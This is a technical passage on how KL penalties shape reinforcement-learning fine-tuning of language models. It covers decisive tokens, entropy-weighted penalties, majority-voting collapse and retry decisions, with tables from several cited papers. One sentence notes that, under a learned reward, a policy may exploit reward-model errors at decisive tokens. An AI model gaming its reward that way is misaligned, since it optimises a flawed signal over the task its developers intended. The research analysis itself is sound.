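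In the two-token tree, the optimal policy's KL at the second token is 3.87 nats higher after A than after B, which is 0.39 in units of reward when $\beta$ is 0.1. If training uses the full horizon, the logged KL parts for A and B should differ by this amount on average after subtracting each token's own log-ratio. With a local penalty, both remainders are zero.

This takes far fewer samples with exact KLs than with sampled log-ratios. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens with a 55/45 split, the sum of the log-ratios had a standard deviation of 3.2 nats, but the exact KLs always add up to 5.0. In real text the prefixes also vary, so some noise remains.

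The KL log alone is not enough for choosing which positions to test. With a local penalty, the first token of the tree has a KL of only 0.0002 nats, although it determines whether almost four more nats follow. Positions where the policy is uncertain are better candidates, along with a random sample of other positions.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a rough idea of the computing time. It identified decisive tokens by changing a token in a correct solution and letting the model finish. Between 6.7% and 9.5% of tokens were decisive, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, testing 1,000 solutions averaging 240 tokens each took 17 hours one at a time and 0.65 hours in batches. Measuring future KL needs more continuations per position, but at only a few positions per response.

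Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the original and trained models. One model wrote the response, and the other chose the token wherever their predictions diverged beyond a threshold. The table shows how many tokens per response they had to change on AIME 2024 to carry over or remove the gains from training.

| Model writing the response | Model supplying tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
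|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Swapping in 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the original model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 5.3% to over 14%, more than the SimpleRL model's own 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as more swaps were allowed, and even the first few had a measurable effect when the main model wrote the rest. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

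This is strong evidence that single tokens have large consequences later in a response, but the tests measured those consequences in accuracy, not KL. Adding up the KLs in the same continuations could show whether a token that changes the answer also changes the later KL.

### Lowering the penalty where the reference model is uncertain

If a few tokens decide the outcome, a uniform penalty might hold the policy back where it needs to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tested this with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it to add numbers of up to $N$ digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning on slightly longer numbers, rewarding only correct results.

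The model's typical mistake was to treat a long number as if it were shorter. This happened at a few tokens where it had to handle the extra digit. Whenever it got one of these tokens wrong, the final answer was wrong too. It was also much less certain there than elsewhere. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio at each position by a measure of the reference model's certainty:

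$$J^{\kappa}, \qquad J = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the effect. The weight is 1 where the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 0 where it gives every token the same probability.

A model that could add seven-digit numbers learned eight-digit addition much better with this penalty than with the standard one, and the gain held for a wide range of $\kappa$. With the standard penalty, the model's probability of getting two of the decisive tokens right rose but often fell back to where it started. Vassoyan and colleagues think the standard penalty probably caused these drops. But their change also weakens the penalty overall, because $J$ is never above 1, and that alone could explain the gain. A run with a smaller uniform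 coefficient would show whether the choice of tokens matters.

The weighting changes how heavily a departure is penalized. It doesn't change the horizon, but it can compensate for a short one. In the two-token tree, the reference model is split 50/50 at the first token, so $J$ is zero there if A and B are the only options. With $\kappa = 1$ and a local penalty, the policy learns to earn the reward 99.8% of the time after A and always after B. The first token carries no penalty, so even this small difference eventually leads the policy to choose B every time. Its score on the original objective is then 0.861, close to the optimum of 0.863 and well above the 0.740 of the ordinary local penalty. This is an original calculation, and the result depends on B having the higher reward. In a real run, noise could easily delay or prevent the shift because the difference is so small.

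The formula also doesn't carry over directly to large models. For a 50/50 choice, $J$ is 0.77 with a vocabulary of 20 characters but 0.94 with one of 150,000 tokens. An exponent of 10 reduces the penalty to 7% of its original size with the small vocabulary, but only to 55% with the large one. The large vocabulary would need an exponent of about 44 for the same effect.

### Token-varying penalties in larger models

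Several methods for larger models follow the same idea. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) uses separate KL and clipping limits for high-entropy and low-entropy tokens, on the grounds that high-entropy tokens mostly belong to reasoning and low-entropy ones to facts or word endings. It changes clipping and KL together, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also applies a stronger penalty to some low-entropy tokens, but mainly to keep the policy from losing variety.

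*MGE-PO* (2026) makes a milder adjustment. A token with zero entropy has 1.2 times the usual coefficient, one with twice the average entropy has 0.8 times, and the penalty falls to zero at six times the average. *MGE-PO* also warns that keeping the average weight at 1 doesn't keep the total penalty constant, because the weights can be correlated with the KL.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) does the opposite, applying a stricter penalty to the most important tokens. The paper's reasoning is that these tokens contribute most to the reward, so the policy has the most to gain from exploiting errors there. The two approaches suit different rewards. When a program checks the result, a stricter penalty on a decisive token only prevents learning, but with a learned reward, that token may be where the policy finds an error to exploit.

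*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results, for a method meant to shorten reasoning. The method divides a response into "core" stretches, where the policy is more confident than its average for that response, and "redundant" ones. Core tokens keep the normal KL penalty. Once the response exceeds a length limit, redundant tokens lose the penalty and an additional term lowers their probability. A second version keeps the KL penalty uniform and adjusts each token's advantage instead. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with average response length in tokens in brackets.

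| Model | Before this training | Selective KL penalty | Uniform KL penalty, adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.7% (5,890) | 42.3% (2,023) | 36.3% (1,806) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 59.6% (4,741) | 56.1% (1,698) | 55.9% (1,993) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 59.6% (5,515) | 62.0% (2,919) | 62.6% (2,992) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4% (6,132) | 61.0% (1,886) | 62.3% (2,026) |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% (6,252) | 62.7% (1,476) | 68.3% (2,313) |

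The selective and uniform penalties both made responses much shorter, so shortening them doesn't require a KL penalty that varies. The uniform penalty also gave higher accuracy on three of the five models. With Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary GRPO reached the same 42.3% accuracy as the selective penalty, but used 4,461 tokens per response. The tests cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, which puts models that write long responses at a disadvantage.

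The additional term probably causes much of the shortening. Its strength depends on the final length of the response, so a redundant token's weight changes with what the policy writes later. The method thus combines a local KL penalty with a length penalty that depends on the whole response. The small GPT-2 benefited from a lower KL penalty at uncertain tokens, but this method's results don't show that larger models do too. None of these papers compares a uniform penalty with a varying one of the same total strength while keeping everything else the same.

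### Changing the answer or the reasoning

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different set of tokens, those of the final answer. It studies training without known solutions, where a response earns a reward if its answer matches the most common answer in its group. Such training often collapses, and the model ends up giving the same answer to every question.

One proposed explanation is that the KL penalty makes training more likely to change the answer than the reasoning. The reward depends only on the answer, and GRPO adds up a non-negative penalty for each token. Changing the reasoning adds a penalty at many tokens, while changing only the answer adds it at a few.

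The weak point is that a few tokens can have a large KL and many tokens a small one. Suppose the reward is either 0 or 1 and $\beta$ is small. Let $s(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives a rewarded answer after the reasoning $y$. The optimal policy is then the reference model's distribution over successful responses, and its KL splits into two parts:

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\log \frac{s(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]}\right]}_{\text{reasoning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[-\log s(y)\big]}_{\text{answer}}$$

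If the rewarded answer is equally likely after any reasoning, the first part is zero and the policy changes only the answer. If the reasoning fully determines whether the answer succeeds, the second part is zero and the policy changes only the reasoning. In the two-token tree, the first token acts as the reasoning and accounts for 0.60 of the optimal policy's 1.37 nats of KL. Ye and colleagues' claim therefore doesn't hold in general for the full objective.

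That claim is closer to the truth for GRPO's local penalty, but for a different reason. Once the policy gives the rewarded answer almost every time, whatever reasoning came before it, nothing favours the better reasoning. The penalty on the reasoning tokens then pulls them back to the reference model, as it did with the first token of the tree.

With majority voting, changing the answer adds especially little to the KL divergence. If the most common answer already has a probability of 40%, always giving it adds only 0.9 nats, whereas raising a correct answer from 1% to near certainty after bad reasoning adds 4.6 nats. But Ye and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.005, so even 4.6 nats lowers the reward by only 0.023. The penalty was too weak to have much influence on where the policy changed.

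The measurements fit an explanation based on the reward. With majority voting, the KL at answer tokens rose sharply while the KL at reasoning tokens rose slowly. Removing the training signal from the answer tokens prevented the collapse. Training also stayed stable when these tokens received 25% of the usual reward gradient, but slowly deteriorated at 50% and quickly collapsed at 75%. These runs varied the reward's effect on the answer and did not test changes to the penalty or its horizon.

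The KL log should be broken down by position. After a long run with majority voting, for example, accuracy was near zero although the overall KL was low. The breakdown should include sums as well as averages, since 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 reasoning tokens adds up to 10 nats, which may be more than the total for a short answer.

### Writing an attempt and deciding to retry

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, also derive an imbalance from the number of tokens. They divide a response into attempts at a solution and decisions about whether to stop or try again. An attempt of $L$ tokens has $L$ KL terms, while a decision has only one. They argue that the reward affects both equally, so the penalty restrains how the model writes attempts and leaves it relatively free to improve its decisions.

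A local penalty removes the imbalance at the level of single tokens. A 500-token attempt has 500 KL terms, but the reward also acts on each of its tokens. A token with a log-ratio of 2 gets the same penalty whether it belongs to an attempt or a decision. Counting tokens is also a reliable guide only if they all depart from the reference model by similar amounts, and Meng and colleagues found almost no change at most positions.

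When future KL is counted, the imbalance can even reverse. Stopping avoids all further KL, while trying again adds the KL of a complete new attempt. A 500-token attempt averaging 0.01 nats per token adds 5 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.2 at a $\beta$ of 0.04. Even if the current answer is certainly wrong, another try is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. The recursion in Zhao and colleagues' theorem includes this future penalty, but their conclusion relies on the immediate penalty alone.

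They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers and tested it on other lengths. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on examples with self-correction did about equally well on three-digit by five-digit problems. On three-digit by six-digit problems, reinforcement learning scored 90% and fine-tuning scored 49%. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the scores were 34% and 0%.

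The difference came largely from the models' decisions to keep or reject their answers. Both models nearly always kept correct answers. On the harder problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while the fine-tuned model rejected almost none. If a first attempt is right 20% of the time and the model rejects half of its wrong answers, its final accuracy rises to 33%.

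This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the decision to retry, but little evidence about the effect of the KL penalty, because the comparison was with supervised fine-tuning rather than a different penalty. A direct test would train the same model with no penalty, a local penalty and a full-horizon penalty, then compare how often each version rejects a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues use phrases such as "Let me recompute" to locate decisions. The same phrases would also mark where to log the KL part of the weight and resample both choices.
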